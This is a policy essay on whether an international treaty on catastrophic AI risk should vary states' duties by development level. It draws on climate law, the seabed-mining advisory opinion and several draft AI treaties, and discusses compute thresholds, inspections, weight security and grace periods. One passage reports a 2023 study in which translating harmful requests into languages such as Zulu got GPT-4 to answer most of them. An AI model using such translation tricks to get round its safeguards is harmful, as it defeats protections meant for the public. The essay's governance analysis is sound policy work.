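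Rajamani argues that differential treatment should not defeat a treaty's purpose. She adds that it should stop when the relevant differences between states disappear, because it depends on those differences. She concedes that people disagree about which differences are relevant and when they have disappeared.

In a treaty on single-actor risks, the relevant difference between states for the core duty of supervising developers is whether they could host a dangerous one. National income is a poor guide to this, because a foreign company can fill a building in a poor country with advanced chips. That country could lose any exemption from supervising developers on the day the building opens, but continue to receive help with the cost for decades because it is still poor.

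Climate lawyers have found it hard to say when a country has changed category. The International Court of Justice described a spectrum, with developed states at one end, the least developed at the other, and between them many countries that have grown much richer since 1992. Judge Xue Hanqin counted about 40 developed states, 44 least developed ones and 110 in between, and objected that the court gave no criteria for the middle group. Rajamani replies that the climate treaties have never had specific criteria for any group. The original list of developed countries roughly matched OECD membership, and states in effect placed themselves on it.

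Under the Paris Agreement, states also choose their own emissions targets and explain why they consider them fair. No body decides what each country's fair share is. This has kept nearly every state in the agreement, but it would work poorly for assigning duties to states that host dangerous developers, because those that most wanted a light duty would choose one. States could still dispute a capability threshold, but they would be arguing about a specific number.

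French and Rajamani consider differential treatment the best way to bring very different states into an environmental agreement. The legal scholar Philippe Cullet rejects the criticisms that it should be only temporary and that it undermines environmental outcomes. Both positions are persuasive for problems where every partial effort helps. For a single-actor risk, varying the support offered could achieve much of the same effect without exempting the developer that everyone is worried about.

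### Nauru and the international seabed

Judges have considered whether poor states may supervise private companies less strictly. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs a state sponsor to explore for minerals on the seabed beyond national waters. Nauru sponsored such a company in 2008. ASIL's *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber* describes Nauru as a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, with fewer than 10,000 people and an economy of $34 million a year.

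Nauru did not have the money or technology to mine the seabed itself, so it had to rely on a private company. It then began to worry that it might have to pay for that company's accidents. A state that permits mining on its own land generally risks only what it already has, such as its natural environment, but Nauru argued that a sponsor of seabed mining could lose more than that. Nauru asked for a legal ruling, and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates the mining, put three broader questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS).

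In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the judges found unanimously that rich and poor sponsors have the same general responsibilities and liability. The convention favours developing countries in several specific provisions, but none of these covers a sponsor's general responsibilities or liability. The judges also reasoned that if poor states had lighter duties, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries there to escape stricter controls, and sponsors "of convenience" would spread. French (2011), in *From the Depths*, doubts that the comparison with ships' flags of convenience is exact, but agrees that differing standards would undermine a uniform system.

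The judges allowed one exception. Mining regulations require sponsors to take precautions against serious threats before the science is certain. This rule comes from the Rio Declaration, under which states act "according to their capabilities", so a developed state may have to do more. The judges tied the requirement to each state's scientific knowledge and technical capability in the relevant field, rather than treating all developing countries alike. The separate duty to apply "best environmental practices" is the same for all states.

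Under a similar exception in an AI treaty, a rich state might have to investigate whether a new training method is dangerous, while a poorer one could rely on other people's research. Once experts had established that developers should run a particular test before releasing a model, both states would have to enforce it. This division of labour seems sensible for familiar dangers but is riskier for new ones, because a developer in the poorer state might be the only one using the dangerous method. Richer states would need to share their research quickly, and somebody would have to examine methods used only in poorer countries.

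The convention partly offsets its equal duties with preferences for developing countries. An applicant for a mining area must propose two sites of similar value. The Authority grants it one and reserves the other for itself and developing countries. States must also promote technology transfer and offer training to people from developing countries. These preferences help poor states take part without permitting their contractors to do more damage.

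The ruling on liability partly addressed Nauru's worry. A sponsor pays only if it failed in its own duties and the failure caused the damage. If it passed suitable laws and enforced them properly, it owes nothing for its contractor's mistakes. This resembles the due-care standard that Varian's analysis supports for weakest-link goods. ITLOS acknowledged that some victims might receive nothing as a result and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. In July 2011 the Authority approved the applications from Nauru's company and a similar one from Tonga, so equal duties did not keep two very small states out.

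In seabed mining, a state takes on a sponsor's duties under the convention voluntarily and can avoid them by refusing to sponsor anyone. An AI developer, by contrast, can rent chips in a country whose government never invited it. The government would then have to supervise an industry it did not choose, which strengthens its claim to outside help.

Equal duties also bind only the treaty's members. In 2025 an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, the Canadian firm that now owns Nauru's contractor, asked the United States for permission to mine in international waters. The company was looking for an alternative to the common rules and found one in the world's richest country, which has never joined the convention.

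### How much care a poor state must take

The seabed judges described a sponsor's main duty as due diligence, which means making proper efforts to prevent harm without guaranteeing success. They said the standard should be stricter for riskier activities and could rise with scientific knowledge, but they did not mention a state's level of development. French considers this inconsistent because the judges treated precaution as part of due diligence, so if precaution can vary with capability, due diligence should be able to vary too.

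French prefers the approach of the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN. Its 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. The Commission holds states to the standard of a "good Government" and expects more of those with developed economies and strong institutions. A state's economic level counts in judging its efforts but cannot free it from the duty, and even a poor state must watch over hazardous activities in its territory.

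The required care also rises with the hazard, and the Commission wants much stricter policies and enforcement for "ultrahazardous" activities. For a poor state with a dangerous AI developer, limited means would therefore lower the standard while the hazard would raise it. The Commission offers no formula for combining the two, but it is hard to see how a small budget could outweigh a possible worldwide catastrophe.

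The two factors have a long history. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the Alabama, a warship that attacked Union merchant ships. The United States later accused Britain of failing to stop it, and the dispute went to arbitration. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their own affairs, while the United States wanted diligence in proportion to the importance of the matter and the strength of the state. The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend laws that were too weak. By the same reasoning, a government today could hardly excuse a reckless AI project by saying it had no law on AI.

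In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice made capability a key factor in what a state must do to prevent harm. Each state must use "all the means at its disposal", which differ from country to country. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it, its failure to prevent harm might not be a breach. But the court also said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption, and that a state must do more as its economy grows. It applied a stringent standard to climate change because the threat is serious.

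The court also recalled its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, in which due diligence depended partly on a state's capacity to influence events. By that measure, some poor states are quite capable. Such a state may have more influence over a data centre in its territory than the US government does, because it can cut off the electricity.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has moved in the same direction since 2011. Völkerrechtsblog's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2024) reports that the full tribunal found elements of differentiated responsibility in the duty to prevent marine pollution. The tribunal also linked capability to assistance, because weaker states need help from better-placed states to meet their environmental responsibilities.

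That link is essential for a single-actor risk. The law of due diligence is largely about whether a state is to blame. Suppose a treaty requires ten inspections a year in a country whose staff can manage only four. If they do those four well, the country may have a good legal excuse for missing the other six, but a dangerous training run could continue at a site nobody visited. The treaty should therefore still require all ten, and use the country's capability to decide how many foreign inspectors must come and who pays them.

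An offer of help would also weaken a state's excuse that it lacks capability. The Commission's articles require states to seek assistance from international organisations where necessary, and the court expects states to use readily available technology. A government that refused free inspectors would probably struggle to use its own lack of inspectors as an excuse.

Shipping offers a precedent for a uniform standard. The International Maritime Organization follows a principle of "no more favourable treatment", which Völkerrechtsblog contrasts with common but differentiated responsibilities. A poor country's ship has to meet the same technical rules as a rich country's. Countries can still receive help to train inspectors and crews.

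It is less certain how far existing law covers AI. The Commission's articles are not a treaty, though both courts have relied on their commentary. The articles apply to harm that crosses borders through physical consequences, so an engineered pandemic would probably qualify, but an attack that only damaged data might not. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the human right to life already oblige states to regulate AI's risk of human extinction. If they are right, an exemption in an AI treaty would not by itself free a state from that obligation.

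Their argument depends on the disputed legal status of precaution. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law. But the Chamber also said that a state must not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks", a threshold that French considers much lower than the usual one of serious or irreversible damage. The difference may not matter for the worst AI risks, because human extinction would clearly be irreversible. It is harder to establish whether a particular developer's work makes extinction plausible.

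### The objection from latecomers

Critics of equal duties can accept all of this and still object that a common rule affects states very unequally. The leading companies built their models and data centres without such a rule. If governments now restrict the most powerful training runs, the leaders keep their models, customers and experience, while countries that did nothing to create the risk lose the chance to catch up. The leaders' governments may also have chosen the limit.

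Even a modest rule can favour large companies. Suppose compliance costs each developer $20 million. That is about 0.3 per cent of the estimated cost of the Horinger campus, but about 3 per cent of the cost of a cluster a tenth of the size. A capability threshold that falls as training methods improve makes the problem worse, because a company in a developing country could face inspection for a smaller run than American companies once carried out without any. Lowering the threshold has a good safety reason, but it will look unfair to people in that country.

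The loss is easy to exaggerate, because a limit on the most dangerous systems would still let every country train smaller models and use AI in its hospitals and schools. Most governments have no leading developer now, so they would lose only the option of having one later. That option can still be valuable, since a government may want a leading company for military security or bargaining power as well as profits.

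A lighter core duty for developing countries would be a bad remedy. Most of them have no dangerous developer, so exempting the few that do would expose the rest to a harm they had no part in creating. The exemption would favor an AI company over the people of developing countries, and that company might well be foreign, like those the seabed judges had in mind.

### Compensation and a say in the rules

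A better answer is to keep the duty equal, compensate the states that lose most from it and give them votes on where the threshold lies and when it changes, so that the leading states could not place it just above their own latest models. Compensation would have to cover more than inspectors' salaries, and could include access to advanced models, computing time and a share of the profits from systems that others are allowed to build. The leading states would also have to obey the limit themselves, or the treaty would protect their position however much they paid.

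Even a very small country can make a difference if it has a voice. The Authority's council did not adopt Nauru's questions as written, but without Nauru's request, it might have been years before the judges clarified sponsors' liability.

The history of the seabed also shows why critics find this answer insufficient. The 1982 convention provided for an international mining body, the Enterprise, to work for the benefit of all humanity. Several developed countries disliked the arrangement and set up a separate one among themselves. To bring them in, governments rewrote the rules in 1994. According to ASIL, they effectively shelved the Enterprise, and French notes that the new system relied more on markets and much less on redistribution. In 2011, the judges confirmed that poor states that sponsored mining had the same responsibilities as rich ones, even though the benefits had shrunk. Developing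 countries have also waited years for promised climate finance.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty caused similar resentment. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. More than fifty years later, the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory. Non-nuclear members vastly outnumber the five at review conferences, but their votes have not led any of the five to disarm.

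Compensation also cannot easily replace independence. A donor can offer access to its models relatively safely because it can withdraw that access later. But this makes access an unreliable substitute for a domestic industry, since the recipient government can lose it after a quarrel with the provider. Members could reduce this problem by letting an international body decide when to suspend access, though a leading state would have to give up some control over its own companies' products.

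Some critics deny that payment is enough. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf wrote in his separate opinion on climate change that differentiated responsibilities should address present and future inequities as well as historical ones. On that view, a payment that covers a poor country's inspection costs but leaves it just as far behind does not remedy the injustice.

These objections are mostly convincing as criticisms of the bargains rich states have offered, but much less so as arguments for letting a developer take greater risks. Those risks would not make up for a broken promise and could kill the people it was made to. The objections do show that poorer states need a way to punish donors who fail to deliver. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach by one party can entitle others to suspend their own obligations, but if poorer states responded to late payments by suspending supervision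 of AI developers, they would put everyone in danger.

An AI treaty could rule out that response and instead suspend a donor's vote on thresholds until it had paid, while inspections continued everywhere. Under the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' dues can similarly lose its vote in the General Assembly.

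## Which duties in an AI treaty could differ between states

Of four detailed plans for a global agreement on AI, only one would vary states' duties by level of development. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work on that plan, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). It would assign obligations by a country's level of development, its technological capacity and its "governance foundation", which presumably means its laws and regulators. This approach is modelled on common but differentiated responsibilities in the climate convention and the special treatment of developing countries in world trade rules. The plan also cites a UN count in which 118 of 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and argues that developing countries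 often bear the burden of complying with rules they had almost no part in writing.

The World Internet Conference also warns of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in one country becomes a risk to all, just as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. This weakest-link argument conflicts with lighter duties for less developed states. The plan gives the job of assessing the most advanced models to the leading developers, which could be based in any country. The two positions could be reconciled by reading the plan as assigning this duty according to technological capacity. A poor country would then acquire the duty when such a developer arrived, which might not happen if the duty depended on the country's level of development.

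*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules that depend on an AI system's risk, not a state's wealth. Each government could decide how to handle negligible risks. Riskier systems would need a licence that met common standards, and still riskier ones would be confined to a joint international laboratory. Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risks until they could be made safe, and every state would have to keep such systems out of the territory it controls. The institutions that apply these rules could differ between states. An international agency would license and audit developers in countries without a qualified body of their own, and an international tribunal could hear cases where national liability law was inadequate.

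Benefit sharing would have its own protocols, which states could negotiate and sign separately. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the safety protocol early because the danger may be close, though they would work on the others at the same time. Developing countries refused a similar sequence in the pandemic talks, and they might well refuse again unless the safety and benefit protocols took effect together.

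Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would apply the same computing threshold to every state. Above it, public AI safety institutes would test each model, accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and states would have to pause any project that the institutes found unacceptably risky. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. States could differ in who tests their models, since regional institutes could serve countries that lack the necessary experts. But the institutes would also set and revise the threshold. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues list belong to six rich countries and the European Union, so poorer states might have little say over the threshold.

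*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would impose the same strict duties on every state but give the United States and China much more power than the others. It would ban all training above 10²⁴ operations. Every state would have 120 days to bring each cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared site. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would control policy and pay the whole regular budget. Amendments would bind every state once the council's members agreed on them. In any country, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

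Governments have so far agreed on much less. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, said that developers of the most capable AI had a particularly strong responsibility for its safety. This statement distinguishes between companies by capability and says little about states. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus two resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, that encouraged help for developing countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

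The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in July 2026, lets every member state debate shared and differentiated responsibility. But the General Assembly set it up only for discussion and limited it to non-military AI. If a later treaty also excluded military AI, the states with the biggest military AI programmes would benefit most from the exemption, and poor countries would hardly benefit.

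### Nine likely duties

An AI treaty would probably contain most of the duties in this table. A state can receive a great deal of help with several of them without doing any less to prevent harm.

| Duty | Closest type of good | Would a lighter version for some states undo it? | What could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most dangerous training | Mutual restraint, against a single-actor risk | Yes, wherever a developer could set up | Compensation for lost opportunities |
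| Licensing | Weakest link | Yes, if developers can choose where to apply | Who issues the licence, and the procedure |
| Securing model weights | Weakest link among places that hold a copy | Yes, in any state that holds one | Who pays for security |
| Control of release | Mutual restraint, against a single-actor risk | Yes | Access to other models |
| Incident reporting | Weaker link | Only if urgent warnings can wait | Detail and timing of full reports |
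| Inspection | Weakest link for visits, single best effort for satellites | Yes, if a dangerous site gets no visit | Who supplies and pays the inspectors |
| Funding | Aggregate effort | No, if others pay enough | Almost everything |
| Safety research | Single best effort | No, if developers everywhere use the results | Who does the research |
| Access to benefits | Club good | No | Poorer states can receive more |

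### Training bans and licences

Exempting a state from a training ban because nobody there could carry out the training may be safe only for a short time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The first review conference under their draft treaty would come after three years, and by then an exempt state could already be home to the world's leading developer.

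The best argument for a weaker ban is that a state with a serious developer might otherwise stay outside the treaty. This could justify a compromise with a powerful state, but it is a weak reason to exempt a state with no such developer. That state would give up much less under the full ban, and exempting it would leave developers a place to move to.

A joint laboratory would be a different kind of exception because it would belong to all the parties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let it train systems that no company may train, which would remove the pressure to race. Scholefield and colleagues would give it no exemption, and they are right that it can have accidents like any other laboratory and needs the same audits. It could still lower the total risk, because five rival companies that each have a 1 per cent annual chance of causing a catastrophe have a combined annual chance of 4.9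 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single laboratory with the same individual risk.

Licensing is a weakest-link problem if developers can apply in whichever country has the loosest requirements. But states can use different procedures and still achieve equal safety. A small state that lacks the staff to apply a copy of American licensing rules may do better with a short law that forbids large training runs without the international agency's approval.

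Other states also depend on the quality of the host's testers. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own jurisdiction, because companies and governments guard the details. Other states would then have to accept the results. Even good testers can offer only limited assurance at present. Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so a licence from a weak regulator would provide very little assurance.

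### Model weights and open release

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and a thief who copies them has the model. Suppose a company stores copies in five countries, each with a 2 per cent chance of theft a year. The chance that somebody steals at least one copy in a year is 9.6 per cent. If weaker security in one country raises the chance of theft there to 20 per cent, the total rises to 26 per cent. Perfect security in the other four countries would reduce that total only to 20 per cent.

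A strict common standard has a drawback for poorer states. Companies may keep their best models out of countries where good security is hard to arrange, and users there would have to rely on servers abroad, where a foreign government could order their access cut off. But a treaty can require the company, which owns the weights and profits from them, to pay for guards and secure equipment wherever it stores a copy, so the standard need not be lower where the host government is poor. Less capable models could have lighter rules in every country.

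Securing a model's weights against theft achieves nothing if the developer publishes them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect rules against openly releasing models that could do widespread harm to be necessary even in their optimistic scenario, in which AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it. A model released in one country is available to attackers in all the others, so a lighter rule for some states would make the duty almost useless.

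Of the duties that would be equal for all states, the duty to keep developers from publishing dangerous open-weight models may burden poorer states the most. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no foreign company can withdraw it, and local engineers can adapt it to languages and needs that large companies neglect. Exempting developers in poor countries would be a bad way to preserve this advantage, because criminals everywhere could use the dangerous models they published. The rule can vary by model instead. Most models could stay open, and a developer could publish a model that is good at finding software flaws after defenders had repaired the flaws it finds. Waiting would help less with a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

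Models that are already public need a different rule. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, many of them probably open. Their draft leaves people free to run these models but bans further training above 10²³ operations. That limit would have to apply everywhere, since anyone can take a downloaded model to the country with the loosest rule.

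### Incident reports and inspections

A treaty has to require every state to give urgent notice of an AI incident. If the same flaw causes trouble in ten countries, a prompt report from any one of them can warn the rest, but if it has appeared in only one, nobody else can give the warning. The full technical account can come later, and a poor state could have more time to write it or ask the international agency to do so.

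A strict duty can also discourage honesty. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. A government that expects the same treatment after reporting an AI accident may prefer to say nothing. This is a good argument for gentler consequences, and perhaps for compensating states that report early, but exempting some states from reporting would not help.

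People other than officials can report incidents too. Scholefield and colleagues would require companies to report harm and would also enable citizens to report it. Scher and colleagues would let whistleblowers report anonymously and have member states offer them asylum. These channels matter most where a government is too weak to notice an incident or has a reason to hide it.

Inspections should be more frequent where the risk is greater, so the same rule would mean few visits to a country with no large clusters and many to a country with fifty. Governments can reasonably object that foreign inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets, which could be a serious loss for a country with a single important company. Strict confidentiality and limits on what inspectors may take away would address this objection better than fewer visits. Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid inspectors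 from removing data or storage devices from a training site.

The draft treaty is weaker on "challenge inspections", which are surprise visits to suspected sites. Every member of the Executive Council must agree to one, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The two states where a dangerous project is most likely would then have the lightest inspection duty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

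Scher and colleagues would partly make up for this by having the United States and China monitor each other with satellites and intelligence services. They doubt that the two countries would join without special powers, and they may be right. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar concession by letting its five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they volunteer, which is a bad model for a single-actor risk.

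### Money, research and benefits

Funding can differ between states more than any other duty, because the agency can pay inspectors with money from any state. But if only the largest powers pay, they may expect to run the agency, as they would under the Scher draft. A small payment from every state weakens their claim to control it. The UN asks its poorest members for 0.001 per cent of its regular budget. At that rate, a state would pay $10,000 a year towards a $1 billion fund.

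Few states need to do safety research if developers everywhere use the results. The best reason to spread the work more widely is that researchers in a handful of countries will overlook problems elsewhere. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got GPT-4 to answer 79 per cent of them. A state with no leading laboratory could test models in its own languages, perhaps better and more cheaply than anyone abroad.

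A treaty can most easily favour poorer countries in how it shares benefits. The World Internet Conference proposes development funds, bonds and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets, along with shared computing power and technology. It says that, relative to average income in their countries, African buyers pay 10 to 30 times as much for AI chips as buyers in rich countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that promises to share AI's profits are more likely to last if governments make them before the profits arrive.

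Some of these benefits could spread the danger. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, but the United States and China would both have to agree to any transfer of chipmaking machines. A developing country could fairly complain that this keeps a profitable industry in a few countries. The restriction is still easier to defend than one on medical AI or supervised computing time, because a new chip factory might later supply clusters that inspectors do not know about. Members could compensate the affected countries with a share of the industry's revenue.

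### A five-year delay for low-income states

A clause allowing low-income Parties to delay implementation of the treaty for five years would delay the ban as well as the paperwork. The clause seems modest because it resembles the Montreal Protocol's grace period for ozone-depleting substances, and because the World Bank counts only about two dozen countries as low-income, few of which have much AI computing.

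Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² training operations in 7.3 days. If the computing needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which those chips could perform in ten months. If it falls sixfold a year, the model will take about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or less than ten days. This progress may well slow, especially if the treaty restricts research into more efficient training, and small clusters tend to gain less from new methods. But a country that could not host a dangerous developer at the start of the delay might be able to do so long before it ended.

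Developers could also arrive from abroad. A developer with a 5 per cent annual risk of causing a catastrophe would have a 14 per cent chance of causing one over three years without supervision.

A safer version would separate the work that needs trained officials from the limits that protect everyone:

1. From the day the treaty takes effect, every Party shall prohibit training above the capability threshold, including any lower threshold that the Parties later adopt.
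2. From the same day, every Party shall admit the international agency's inspectors, tell the agency about large clusters in its territory and report serious incidents within 24 hours.
3. A low-income Party without its own inspectors shall allow training that requires a licence only after the agency has approved it.
4. A low-income Party may take five years to establish its own inspectorate and begin detailed annual reports.
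5. Until then, the agency shall supply inspectors and prepare the reports, using money that donors have paid in advance.

Later changes to the threshold have to apply immediately, or the delay would in effect become an exemption. If the threshold fell sixfold each year and a low-income state kept the original one, after two years its developers could use 36 times as much computing power as developers elsewhere.

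States must also tell the agency about large clusters without delay. Scher and colleagues considered a staged timetable for declaring chips, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100s and another 30 days for those above 10,000, but recognized that it would give states more time to hide chips. A five-year delay would give them far more. The first notice can be short, and companies can do most of the work. Scholefield and colleagues would require cloud providers to identify their customers and report how much computing those customers use, and a company able to rent thousands of chips can handle that paperwork.

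Inspection would also be cheaper with fewer sites. Scher and colleagues suggest moving small clusters into larger monitored data centres while their owners keep using them remotely. A low-income state could gather its clusters at one site, preferably near an international airport.

The support would cost little at first. If a regional team of 40 people served a dozen countries at $250,000 a person, including travel, it would cost $10 million a year, or $50 million over the five years. That is less than 1 per cent of the estimated cost of the Horinger data centre. The cost would rise if developers moved into the region, but the agency could charge them for inspecting them.

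Five years may also be too short for the duties the clause does delay, since most states missed a five-year deadline under the International Health Regulations. The foreign inspectors should therefore stay until local ones have passed a practical test, such as finding a training run that the agency has hidden. A date alone would either remove the foreign inspectors too early or encourage governments to claim that they were ready.

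The government of a low-income state could object that foreigners would decide what its companies may do, while richer states licensed their own companies. The objection is reasonable, and slow approvals could also drive away a local company's investors. The inspectors should answer to all the members, work alongside local officials and decide within a fixed time. If they missed the deadline, the applicant could turn to another accredited institute. Approval should not be automatic after a missed deadline. That would be quicker, but it would let a company train a dangerous model because an office was short of staff.

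### Heavier duties for leading states

A treaty can require more of the leading states without creating a weak link, provided that the minimum for everyone else is high enough. There is good reason to do so, because if every developer meets the same standard, states with many developers account for much more of the risk than states with few. In nuclear power, for example, a plant's annual chance of severe core damage typically has to be below one in 10,000, according to Cass-Beggs and colleagues. If every reactor were exactly at that limit, a country with one reactor would have a 0.01 per cent chance of such an accident each year, while the United States, with 94, would have a chance of about 0.9 per cent.

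Suppose an AI treaty limits each developer's annual risk of causing a catastrophe to 0.1 per cent. One leading state has 20 developers and nine other states have one each, so the total risk is about 2.9 per cent. If the treaty required the leading state to bring each of its developers down to 0.02 per cent, the total would fall to 1.3 per cent without the other nine states having to do anything more.

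If one of the nine received an exemption and its developer's risk rose to 5 per cent, the total would be 6.1 per cent, more than double what it was before the leading state did any extra work. Heavier duties for the leading states are worth adding to a strict minimum, but they cannot make up for exempting a state from that minimum.

Some heavier duties are more likely than others to give the lead to developers under weaker rules. A lower training limit for American and Chinese companies alone would work only until developers elsewhere caught up or some of the companies moved. If Scher and colleagues are right about the next developer, catching up might take a couple of years. Duties to pay for inspectors, publish safety methods, repair widely used software and stockpile vaccines carry much less of this risk. Leading states could also accept more frequent inspections, though companies might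 move to avoid those too if they were much more disruptive than inspections elsewhere.

The treaty could name the leading states or set a second, higher capability threshold for the extra duties. Naming them is simpler for funding, where shares can follow national income and an outdated list does little harm. A threshold is better for testing and inspection because a list can miss a new leader, as the Kyoto Protocol's list missed China.

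Leading states may want something in return. The Scher draft gives its two main payers control of the budget, the thresholds and the inspections. Extra votes on spending would be acceptable in return for extra money, but a veto over inspections at home would not, because it would lighten the core duty for the states whose developers are closest to causing the harm. The United States and China would also each want proof that the other was observing the same limits, and neither could get that proof if both could veto inspections at home.
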